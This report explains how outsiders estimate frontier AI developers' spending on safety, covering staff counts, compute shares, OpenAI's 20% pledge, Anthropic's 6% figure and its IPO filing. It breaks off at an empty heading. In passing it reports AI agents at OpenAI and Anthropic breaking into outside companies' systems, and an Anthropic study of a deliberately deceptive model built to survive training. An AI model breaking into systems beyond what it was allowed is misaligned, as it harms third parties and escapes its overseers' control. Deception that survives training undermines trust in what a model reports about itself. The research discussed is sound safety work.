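# Measuring AI developers' safety investment from outside: methods and limits

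## What is measured, and why outsiders have to estimate it

Safety investment is the money, computing capacity and staff time that an AI developer puts into making its systems less likely to cause harm. The work includes alignment research (getting models to do what their makers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), testing for dangerous abilities, and monitoring for misuse. People interested in the size of this investment focus on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. None of them publishes an audited figure for it. A few have released numbers about themselves that no outsider has checked, and outsiders have to estimate the rest.

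A Bloomberg Opinion columnist, whose piece Mint carried, asked these four companies how many people they employ to work on safety, and they declined to say. The columnist then turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety, out of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the count was too low but again declined to give their own.

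Companies have several reasons to hold such numbers back. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) discusses them in relation to the automation of AI research, where outsiders also depend on what companies release. Collecting the data takes effort, the data may help competitors, and a company seeking investors may prefer to share whatever supports its story. The same reasons apply to safety spending.

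Commercial secrecy, the second of these obstacles, limits even invited reviewers. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic shared internal data and let staff give interviews, then redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

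### Money, compute and people

Safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, according to a draft stock-market prospectus summarised in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Any of the three can be used to measure safety investment.

Money is the most general measure, since compute and people both have a price. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, divides the operating expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, into R&D compute, other compute, staff and a remainder, though it could not separate out staff costs for Anthropic. None of these categories is safety, and company accounts have no line for it. Epoch AI also includes non-cash costs such as pay in shares. Leaving these out would lower both the estimated cost per researcher and the total.

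Compute is the processing capacity that a company uses to train, test or run AI models, measured in chip-hours or money. R&D compute is the part used for research and model development rather than serving customers. Because chips differ in power, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes converting all chip-hours into equivalent hours on one chip model, such as Nvidia's H100, before adding them up. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that outsiders can detect and count compute, and that a cloud provider can tell training from the running of finished models, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

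Safety staff can be counted as heads, full-time posts or hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses documented workweeks, which has the advantage of counting someone who spends one day in five on safety as a fifth of a person. AI agents complicate any such count. OpenAI put the median researcher's use of coding agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that is $600,000, which is comparable to a salary but isn't included in a headcount.

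### The safety share

An amount on its own says little about priorities, because the companies differ so much in size. Most estimates therefore aim at a ratio:

**safety share = resources spent on safety ÷ total resources**

The numerator and denominator must be in the same unit and cover the same period, but an analyst can define each in several ways. The denominator may be total spending, R&D spending, R&D compute, research staff or the whole workforce. Gan's model starts with a lab that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Safety research is therefore 5% of the lab's total compute but 9% of its R&D compute.

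The numerator can vary just as much, depending on what counts as safety. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal with an imaginary company that spends 4% of its compute on research with minimal effects on capabilities and another 4% on classifiers that check for misuse. The company's safety share is 4% of compute if only the research counts, and 8% if the classifiers count too.

Pledges and demands differ in the same way. Gan compares OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, with a 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI R&D budgets go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI's 20% refers to a fixed stock of compute, which becomes a smaller share of the company's total as it adds chips. The third refers to a yearly flow of money and covers ethical use as well as safety. It is therefore impossible to tell from the percentages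 alone which is more demanding.

Denominators also tend to get lost when figures are repeated. Mint's column gives OpenAI's pledge as 20% of its computing power, without the words "secured to date". Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports a figure of 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one July week. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the same figure as the low end of a range for the share of "computing resources" that went to "safety monitoring", which makes the base wider and the activity narrower.

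### An invented lab

Suppose a lab employs 1,000 researchers at $1m each, 80 of whom work on safety, and spends $4bn on R&D compute, $120m of which goes to safety.

- By staff, its safety share is 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8%.
- By compute, it is $120m ÷ $4bn = 3%.
- By money, it is ($80m + $120m) ÷ ($1bn + $4bn) = 4%.

All three shares are correct. If safety researchers cost the same as their colleagues, the money share is the average of the staff and compute shares, weighted by the lab's spending on each: 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 3% = 4%. It is close to the compute share because compute accounts for 80% of spending. If the lab doubles its R&D compute, including the part used for safety, the staff and compute shares don't change, but the money share falls to 3.6% even though the lab spends $120m more on safety.

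Broader denominators lower the percentage further. Including another $3bn of compute for serving customers brings the denominator to $8bn, and the original $200m is 2.5% of that. If the count also includes 1,500 lawyers, salespeople and other staff, the 80 safety researchers are 3.2% of the workforce. An admirer of the lab could quote 8% and a critic 2.5%, both accurately.

A gap between the staff and compute shares is to be expected. According to Anthropic, as reported by Infobae, safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models. But the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that some safety agendas need a great deal of compute, either for experiments beforehand or for monitoring models as they run. A low compute share may therefore reflect the kind of safety work a lab does as well as the amount.

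### Four sources of error

The invented lab's data are perfect, so its estimates vary only because the definitions differ. Errors in classification, coverage and timing also distort real estimates, as do the incentives of whoever reports them.

Classification error comes from counting work or people in the wrong category. Glass.ai counted people with titles as vague as "member of technical staff", participants in bug bounties (schemes that reward people for reporting flaws) and fellows on temporary contracts, so its safety list could include people who do little safety work. Anthropic complained that an estimate of 119 safety staff left many out, saying that safety work runs through all its key teams. There is also no agreed list of what counts as safety work. Glass.ai included security and protecting users from psychosis, while Infobae's examples of the work covered by Anthropic's compute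 figure are alignment, interpretability and evaluations.

Mixed work, which advances both safety and capabilities, is the hardest to classify, and the choice changes the safety share. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it to make models more useful, and safety researchers have studied it as a possible way to remove deception. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes an Anthropic team in 2023 trying to build a deceptive model that would stay deceptive after such training. If the invented lab spends a further $100m of its $4bn on improving the method, its safety share by compute is 3% if the project counts as capabilities and 5.5% if it counts as safety. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work.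 According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic counted compute that advanced both equally as capabilities. Both rules give a lower safety share than counting such projects as safety would.

Coverage error occurs when a source leaves out people, projects or costs. A search of public profiles misses employees who have none, which lowers the numerator. Gaps in the denominator can be large, and they raise the estimated safety share. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists two doubtful cases. The first is how much of Google DeepMind's compute supports ordinary business activities rather than frontier research. The second is whether a developer's total should include the partner clouds that also run its models, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do for OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Leaving that capacity out raises safety's share of all compute but doesn't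 change its share of R&D compute.

Timing matters more here than in most industries because the totals grow so fast. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses rose from $2.33bn in the first half of 2025 to $8.95bn in the first half of 2026. Dividing safety spending from the first period by compute spending from the second would give about a quarter of the first period's true share. Safety work can also grow quickly. OpenAI says that its documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, and that growth picked up after July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, so a count from June would already be out of date. Growth in safety work doesn't necessarily raise its share of the total. If the invented lab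 went from 80 safety researchers to 142 while its research staff grew from 1,000 to 1,770, the safety share would still be 8%.

The reporter's incentive acts mostly through the other three factors, by influencing which rule, which costs and which week the reporter picks. A company that presents itself as careful gains from a high number, and a critic or a departing employee may gain from a low one. Companies don't always make the choice that favors them, and Anthropic's treatment of mixed work lowered its own figure. But the figure is still self-reported, meaning the company published it about itself and no outsider has checked it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to have independent evaluators, with access to internal systems and data, monitor numbers of this kind. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish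 them where misreporting carries a penalty, ideally in their financial disclosures.

### Eight kinds of evidence

Outsiders have eight kinds of evidence. The last column of the table gives the typical error for each, but a particular source may well err in the opposite direction.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Unit | Most likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statements | The company | Compute or people, seldom money | Too high: the company chooses the definition, the period and the denominator |
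| Financial filings | The company, under securities law | Money | Too low, if the analyst divides by total spending, which includes the cost of serving customers; the safety amount has to come from elsewhere |
| Leaked documents and court records | Insiders, litigants, journalists | Money or compute | Too low: people tend to release what embarrasses the company |
| Budget reconstructions | Outside analysts | Money | Too low, where safety work inside other teams leaves no trace; wide margins both ways |
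| Staff counts | Outside analysts, from public profiles and job advertisements | People | Too low: many who work on safety have general job titles |
| Staff surveys | The company or outside researchers | People, as working time or opinion | Too high, if staff who care about safety answer more readily |
| Claims by former employees | People who have left, often through the press | Any of the three, often without a number | Too low: the discontented speak up more than the contented |
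| Safety indices | Nonprofits and academics | Scores, in none of the three units | Too high for companies that publish many policies |

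## What companies say about their own safety spending

AI developers make three kinds of statement about the resources they put into safety. Some are promises, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute. Others are measured figures, such as Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026. The rest are general assurances. For example, when an outside count of Anthropic's safety staff came out low, the company answered that safety work runs through all its key teams.

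An outsider can check a statement only if it specifies a unit, a denominator, a period and a definition of safety work. "We spend 10% on safety" specifies none of these. A company could instead state that, between January and March, 10% of the chip-hours it used for R&D went to the projects on an attached list. Anyone with access to its usage records could then check that. A promise also needs a schedule, because without one a company that has delivered little can always say that the rest will come later.

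Some companies give only a general assurance, such as that safety work "runs through" every team. That would be true if each team had one engineer who spent an hour a month on safety, and also if every team spent half its time on it. An analyst therefore can't use the assurance in an estimate unless the company adds a quantity, such as the hours each team spends on a defined list of tasks. The assurance may still be accurate, and it matters to anyone counting staff, because people who do safety work inside other teams seldom have safety in their job titles.

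### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment research. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

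The unit is compute, and "secured to date" fixes the denominator at the amount OpenAI had secured by that day in July, excluding chips it acquired later. Outsiders don't know how much compute this was, or whether "secured" covers chips that OpenAI had reserved but not yet received.

The faster OpenAI's total compute grows, the faster this fixed stock shrinks as a share of it. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023 and its total then tripled every year. The table shows what share of that total 20 units or 5 units would be.

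| Date | Total compute | 20 units as a share | 5 units as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| July 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The real shares probably fall faster, because the growth rate is for spending and a dollar buys more computing power each year. On these assumptions, a fifth of OpenAI's compute in 2026 would be 27 times a fifth of its compute in 2023. Many people nonetheless thought OpenAI had made the larger promise. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which omits "to date" and so seems to include future purchases. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a tweet in which Leike himself used a shorter form, "20% of compute is not a small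 amount".

OpenAI's pledge is less clear about the period the 20% covers than about the total it is taken from. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing one person familiar with the team, that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If OpenAI had secured 100 chips, the first reading would give safety 20 chips for four years, or 80 chip-years of work. The second and third would each give 20 chip-years, and under the third most of the compute would arrive between July 2026 and July 2027.

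The pledge also did not assign the compute to any one team. OpenAI promised it to the problem of aligning superintelligence, described the Superalignment team as its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many other teams to contribute. Compute that those teams used could therefore count towards the 20%, but someone would have to decide which of their work qualified.

### What OpenAI delivered

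OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, when Sutskever and Leike left. It told the roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other parts of the company. Kahn then spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI did not set the compute aside. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and received far less than the pledge implied. Between budget rounds, researchers could request additional "flex" capacity for new projects, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. The team had to bargain for its share, and the sources said only Sutskever had enough influence to do so. He lost that influence after November 2023, when he voted with the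 board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the company soon rehired. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse then, while another said it had existed from the start.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. But Leike wrote publicly when he left that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in a post on X. They thanked him and wrote that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work" as the stakes rose with each model. They also argued for rigorous testing of models under development. As Kahn reports it, the reply included no figure for compute, although OpenAI's earlier promise had.

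*Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, the news aggregator daily.dev's 2026 summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's allocation at 1–2% of compute. The summary does not specify which total the percentage refers to. If OpenAI's compute tripled in a year, it had grown about 2.5-fold by the time the team closed, and 1–2% of that larger total would equal 2.5–5% of the July 2023 amount. The upper end is what the team should have had if the pledge meant 5% a year. If the 1–2% refers to the July 2023 amount, it falls well short of 5% a year but matches the reading of the pledge in which most of the compute arrives in the fourth year.

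The evidence that the team got much less than 20% is good, because several insiders agree, one of the team's leaders complained in public, and OpenAI gave no figure to contradict them. It is uncertain how much less the team got, and the New Yorker may have spoken to some of the same people as Kahn. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke its pledge as worded, because the four years run until July 2027 and other teams' work may count. But a company that planned to deliver most of the compute late would have had little reason to close the team meant to use it. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much compute it has used on the problem since 2023.

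### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's figure describes compute it had already used. On 17 September 2026, the company published measurements of how much of its AI research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The compute measurements cover all the computing resources it used between 13 and 20 July, according to *אנתרופיק מציגה*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. About 6% of the compute used for AI R&D went to safety, a category that includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations.

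Anthropic's statement gives a unit, a denominator, a period and at least a rough definition. It also counts work split evenly between safety and capabilities as capabilities work, and Soni reports that Anthropic called its figures conservative for this reason.

The effect of Anthropic's rule depends on how much work advances safety and capabilities equally. Suppose a lab uses 1,000 units of R&D compute, with 60 going to safety and 40 to this mixed work. Under Anthropic's rule, none of the mixed work counts as safety, so the lab's safety share would be 6%. Counting half of it would give 8%, and counting all of it would give 10%. With only 5 units of mixed work, the three figures would range from 6% to 6.5%. If a company published the mixed category separately, readers could apply whichever rule they preferred.

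The rule also applies only to evenly mixed work. Much research helps one side more than the other, and if a company counts a project that is 60% safety entirely as safety, it raises the safety share. So the rule lowers the estimate but doesn't guarantee that the estimate as a whole is too low.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, lean in the same direction as Anthropic for a different reason. They want a definition of capabilities work that governments or companies could use to limit the compute used for it, and that holds up when companies relabel projects to avoid the limit. They think it is worse to let capabilities research through under another name than to restrict some harmless work by mistake. They consider counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, which would be simple and hard to evade,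 but reject this partly because companies could then no longer use their remaining compute to improve safety. A definition of this kind suits a limit on capabilities work, but it would underestimate safety investment if used to measure it.

Anthropic also acknowledged that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, since some safety research depends more on human expertise, and that companies have no standard method for such measurements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together.

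Measuring a single week adds further uncertainty because compute use is uneven. A large training run can take up much of a company's capacity for weeks and then end. If the lab in the example uses 1,000 units during a training run and 600 between runs, while its safety work stays at 60, its safety share rises from 6% to 10% when the run ends. A company could therefore report a higher share by picking a quiet week. Anthropic gave its dates, but readers would need data from more weeks to tell whether this one was typical.

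Converting the 6% to dollars also requires an estimate of how much Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure for R&D. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $770m a week. If R&D took half of that, 6% would be about $23m for the week. It would be about $14m if R&D took 30%, and about $32m if R&D took 70%.

### What the 12% means

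Anthropic published a second figure, 12%, alongside the 6%, and press reports interpret it in three ways. Soni reports that 6% of research compute went to safety, "rising to 12 per cent for research carried out by AI itself". Globes, Business Today and Infobae likewise report that 12% of the compute used for AI-led R&D went to safety. Ghaffary reports that safety's share ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead treats 12% as the share of all R&D compute used for AI-driven work, whether or not it was for safety.

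Soni's reading is almost certainly correct. Four reports in three languages share it, and three of them appeared within about a day of Anthropic's post. Globes quotes the denominator as "AI-led" R&D, Anthropic's term in the post for work that AI performs. EconoTimes, which published more than five weeks later, took the 12% to be the share of compute available to AI research agents. The mistake is understandable because, as EconoTimes notes, Anthropic also discussed limiting that share.

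On this reading the two figures fit together in a simple equation. If *a* is the AI-led part of R&D compute and *s* is safety's share of the rest, then

**6% = 12% × a + s × (1 − a)**

Safety's share of the remaining compute can't be negative, so *a*, the AI-led share of compute, can be at most about one half. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of its R&D work in August. That is a share of work, not compute, but if *a* were also 26%, safety would take about 3.9% of the remaining compute. AI-led research would then devote three times as large a share of its compute to safety as the rest does. That may only be because large training runs, which use a great deal of compute and do little for safety, fall outside the AI-led part.

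Because of these errors, a reader of Ghaffary's range might take its midpoint, 9%, as the best estimate of Anthropic's safety share, though that is 1.5 times the company's own figure for all R&D. A reader of EconoTimes would conclude that AI-led research used 12% of R&D compute. The two safety figures show only that this share was at most about 50%.

### Later figures and other companies

Anthropic promised to publish these measurements regularly, but it appears not to have published a second set by mid-November 2026. In late October, EconoTimes was still reporting the figure from the July week as the latest.

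No other frontier developer seems to have published a comparable share. OpenAI's closest figure is a 77% rise in its documented workweeks on safety and alignment, which can't be converted into a share without the total. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear to have released neither a share nor a growth rate.

OpenAI has been more open about capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post with several years of the company's model results on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The blogger thezvi discusses the post in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pachocki acknowledged that the results give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. The results may help developers agree on limits, but they only measure what OpenAI's models can do and don't show how much compute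 the company spends on making them safe.

### When a voluntary statement is informative

A statement is evidence of high safety spending if companies that spend a lot are more likely to make it than companies that spend little. General assurances are weak evidence because both kinds of company have reason to give them and lose nothing by doing so. Suppose an analyst thinks a company is equally likely to be a high or a low spender, and expects 95% of high spenders and 90% of low spenders to say they take safety seriously. If the company says so, the probability that it is a high spender rises from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose that false figures carry a penalty, and that 40% of high spenders but only 5% of low spenders would publish figures showing that a large share of their spending goes to safety. A company that publishes such figures has an 89% probability of being a high spender.

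How much a company risks by making a false statement depends partly on the penalty and the chance of exposure. OpenAI's pledge carried no reported legal penalty, and the company had also made exposure less likely. According to Kahn, its exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising it and allowed it to take back their vested shares if they did. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Outside checks would make exposure much more likely. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that third-party auditors would let a company show credibly what share of its compute goes to AI R&D.

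A specific statement is easier to contradict than a vague one. Because OpenAI had named a number, Kahn's sources could say that the Superalignment team never got near 20%. No insider could show in the same way that OpenAI had failed to "keep elevating" its safety work. The pledge also had no schedule, which weakened it from the beginning, because insiders could report a shortage but not a missed deadline.

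Repeated disclosure helps because a company that publishes only once can choose a time when its figure looks good. If it commits to publishing every quarter by the same method, it can't know in advance which figures will look good, and readers will notice if it changes the definition or stops publishing. Anthropic's 6% figure will become much more useful if the company keeps its promise to publish regularly.

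Even a single figure is somewhat more credible when it is unflattering. A company that only wanted to impress could have led with the 12%, or counted mixed work as safety. But a modest number labeled "conservative" may also make a company look candid, and there was no rival's figure to make Anthropic's look low. Anthropic's choices are a reason to doubt that it deliberately inflated the estimate, but they are weak evidence about whether it made honest mistakes in sorting projects.

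### Why silence is hard to read

According to a well-known argument in economics, outsiders should treat a company's silence about its safety spending as a bad sign. If companies could prove at no cost what share of their spending goes to safety, the one with the highest share would publish it. The next highest would then publish too, to avoid being mistaken for a company with a lower share, and so on until only the company with the lowest share had a reason to stay silent.

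The argument assumes that every company knows its own share, can prove it, and loses nothing by publishing it. None of this holds for frontier developers. A company may never have sorted its compute into safety and capabilities. Even if it has, it can't prove much without a standard method or an auditor. Publishing also exposes it to criticism that rivals avoid by not publishing. Anthropic is the only frontier developer whose safety share of compute is public, so it is the only one critics can attack for a low share. A company with a share of 10% might see that and decide not to publish.

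In the numerical example, 60% of high spenders and 95% of low spenders publish no figure. An analyst who sees no figure should lower the probability that the company is a high spender from 50% to about 39%. If hardly any company of either kind measures its safety share, the probability barely changes.

A company's failure to publish the share of its resources that goes to safety is more informative if the company has measured something similar and has published other sensitive data. OpenAI documents its staff's time by type of work, and it released perplexity results that it knew would help competitors. Secrecy towards rivals is therefore a weaker explanation for OpenAI's silence than it would be for a company that publishes nothing. The share may be embarrassingly low, but OpenAI may also not have agreed internally on what counts as safety work, or may see no benefit in publishing a number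 that people could compare with its 2023 pledge.

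## What financial filings show and leave out

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, usually a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement includes a prospectus with accounts that show the company's costs. Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first standalone company building frontier AI to list. The S-1 gives outsiders good denominators for calculating a safety share, but it apparently doesn't include a figure for safety investment to use as the numerator.

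### Anthropic's costs

The table shows Anthropic's revenue and main costs in billions of dollars. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports the 2025 costs from a draft that reporters saw in September. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports the half-year figures from the public S-1, and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports the nine-month figures from the S-1's first amendment. Operating expenses for the half-year are revenue plus the operating loss of $693m.

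| | 2025 | January–June 2026 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 16.29 | 33.24 |
| Operating expenses | 12.65 | 16.98 | 34.50 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 7.33 | 8.95 | 18.81 |
| Compute as a share of operating expenses | 58% | 53% | 55% |

The expense totals in filings are better denominators than outsiders had before. Epoch AI had used press reports of Anthropic's projections to estimate the company's 2025 expenses at $9.7bn, which was about $3bn too low. Using that estimate as the denominator would overstate the share spent on safety by about 30%.

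Anthropic sorts its costs by function, and each of the three main lines includes compute. Cost of revenue is what it costs to run Claude for paying customers. R&D is mostly compute for training and research, and includes Anthropic's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing includes the cut that cloud platforms and other resellers take.

Anthropic's cost of revenue was $2.38bn in the first half of 2026, equal to at most 27% of its compute bill. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost no more than $640m and that at least $5.93bn, about two thirds of all compute spending, went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic manages compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose the split. Its full R&D line, which rose about fivefold in a year, includes other research costs as well as compute.

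Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, roughly 170% more than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months grew by 329%. If safety spending had grown only as fast as headcount, it would have fallen by more than a third relative to compute spending. The headcount can be used to calculate the share of staff who work on safety only if the number of safety staff is known, and SEC rules don't require a company to disclose it.

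Some of the totals need adjusting before they are used to calculate safety's share of spending. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that third-quarter expenses included $2.0bn of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program. Excluding these charges would raise safety's share of operating expenses by about an eighth. The quarter also included $5.0bn of compute under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Safety's share of compute spending may therefore differ from its share of chip-hours, depending on which projects Anthropic charges for the more expensive capacity.

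Two other large numbers in the filing are unsuitable as denominators. Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104bn, but $94bn of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which rose with the company's valuation. The $895bn of purchase commitments and leases is mostly future spending on compute.

### What the S-1 says about safety

The September draft gave no amount for safety research, as The Indian Express noted, and Anthropic described the returns on its safety investments as unclear. The public version appears to give no amount either. None of the three main cost lines is for safety, and there is no sign that the amendments added one. The first amendment, on 2 November, updated the accounts and added text about Anthropic's safety framework. By Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, the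 company had filled in the number of shares and the price range.

Anthropic has not yet filed a quarterly report. Its registration took effect on 18 November, and it expected trading to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Since the prospectus already covers the third quarter, the next regular report should be the annual one for 2026, due by the end of March 2027.

The prospectus describes some safety measures, but their cost may never appear as an expense. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protections against technology theft. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after its models broke into outside systems. A delay like this can be expensive if competitors get ahead. But Anthropic has to pay for much of its compute even if the compute goes unused,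 so total expenses may barely change.

Enforcing its rules on customers can also cost Anthropic revenue. It estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 ($1.7bn to $2.3bn) came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. If Anthropic had cut these customers off sooner, it would have lost some of this money, and its accounts would have shown lower revenue rather than higher safety spending. Some of the violations may have been unrelated to safety, so the full amount does not measure what stricter safety enforcement would cost.

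The new text in the first amendment concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for matching safeguards to the abilities of its models. Anthropic warns that it may "imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration in progress due to AI. That could trigger further safety requirements and raise Anthropic's safety costs, but investors don't know how much it spends on safety now.

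A prospectus is also written for investors, unlike a blog post about safety. thezvi concludes from a close reading of the S-1 that Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety and tries to sound like a normal company. If so, the usual incentive to exaggerate safety spending may be weaker here, or even reversed, because investors could see such spending as reducing profits.

Anthropic's view of how safety research works also makes spending harder to classify. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, the company argues that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer. Anyone who accepts this could sincerely count much of the R&D budget as safety spending. Anthropic did not do so in its July compute figures, although no accounting rule would have prohibited it.

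### Why the accounts have no safety line

Companies can sort costs by function (the part of the business they serve) or by nature (what the money buys, such as labour or computing). Safety is the purpose of some of the work, so it fits neither category, and US accounting rules seldom require companies to report costs by purpose.

Rule 5-03 of the SEC's Regulation S-X sets out the main lines of an income statement, including cost of sales, and selling and administrative expenses. Under Topic 730 of the Accounting Standards Codification, the US rulebook for company accounts, a company generally records R&D as an expense when the work takes place. It must disclose the total for each period but needn't break it down by project or aim, so research on detecting deception in a model goes into the same total as research on making it better at coding.

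Some safety work may fall outside R&D. A company might record the cost of screening customers' requests for misuse under cost of revenue, and the pay of staff who enforce its policies under administration. So even an itemised R&D budget could omit some of the company's safety spending.

A newer rule, Accounting Standards Update 2024-03, will require public companies to split each main expense line into categories such as employee pay and depreciation. It applies to annual periods beginning after 15 December 2026, so Anthropic's first breakdown should cover 2027. The breakdown would show how much of the R&D line is pay, which outsiders could use to estimate the average cost of a researcher. Rented compute is not a required category and would probably be included in the remainder, which companies only have to describe in words.

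Under the segment reporting rules in Topic 280, a company reports separately on the parts of its business whose results its chief operating decision maker, usually the chief executive, regularly reviews. Since a 2023 update, it must also disclose significant expenses that it regularly reports to that person and includes in a segment's profit or loss, even if it has only one segment.

If Anthropic regularly reported a significant safety expense to its chief executive as part of its profit figures, it would have to publish the amount. This is the most likely way for a safety line to appear in its filings without a new rule. The lack of such a line suggests that Anthropic doesn't track the expense in this form or doesn't consider it significant. It is weaker evidence that safety spending is low, since managers can set priorities through headcount or chip-hours without seeing a dollar total.

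Companies also decide what to disclose based on whether it is material to investors. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. Courts apply much the same test to decisions about buying and selling shares. In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (1999), SEC staff warned companies against relying only on a percentage threshold, such as 5% of income, to decide whether a misstatement is material.

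By that standard, Anthropic's safety spending could be material even if it is small. If safety work used 6% of the $5.93bn of compute for training, research and internal use, it cost about $360m in the first half of 2026. That is 2% of operating expenses but half the operating loss. Investors might also care because safety affects the company's reputation and legal risks. But a company doesn't have to report a fact just because it matters to investors, and these rules give even less weight to whether it matters to the rest of the public.

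Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which, unlike most listed companies, must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Delaware law requires such a company to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the standards for measuring progress and could include safety spending, but it doesn't have to, and the law doesn't require an audit of the report.

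### What an auditor's opinion covers

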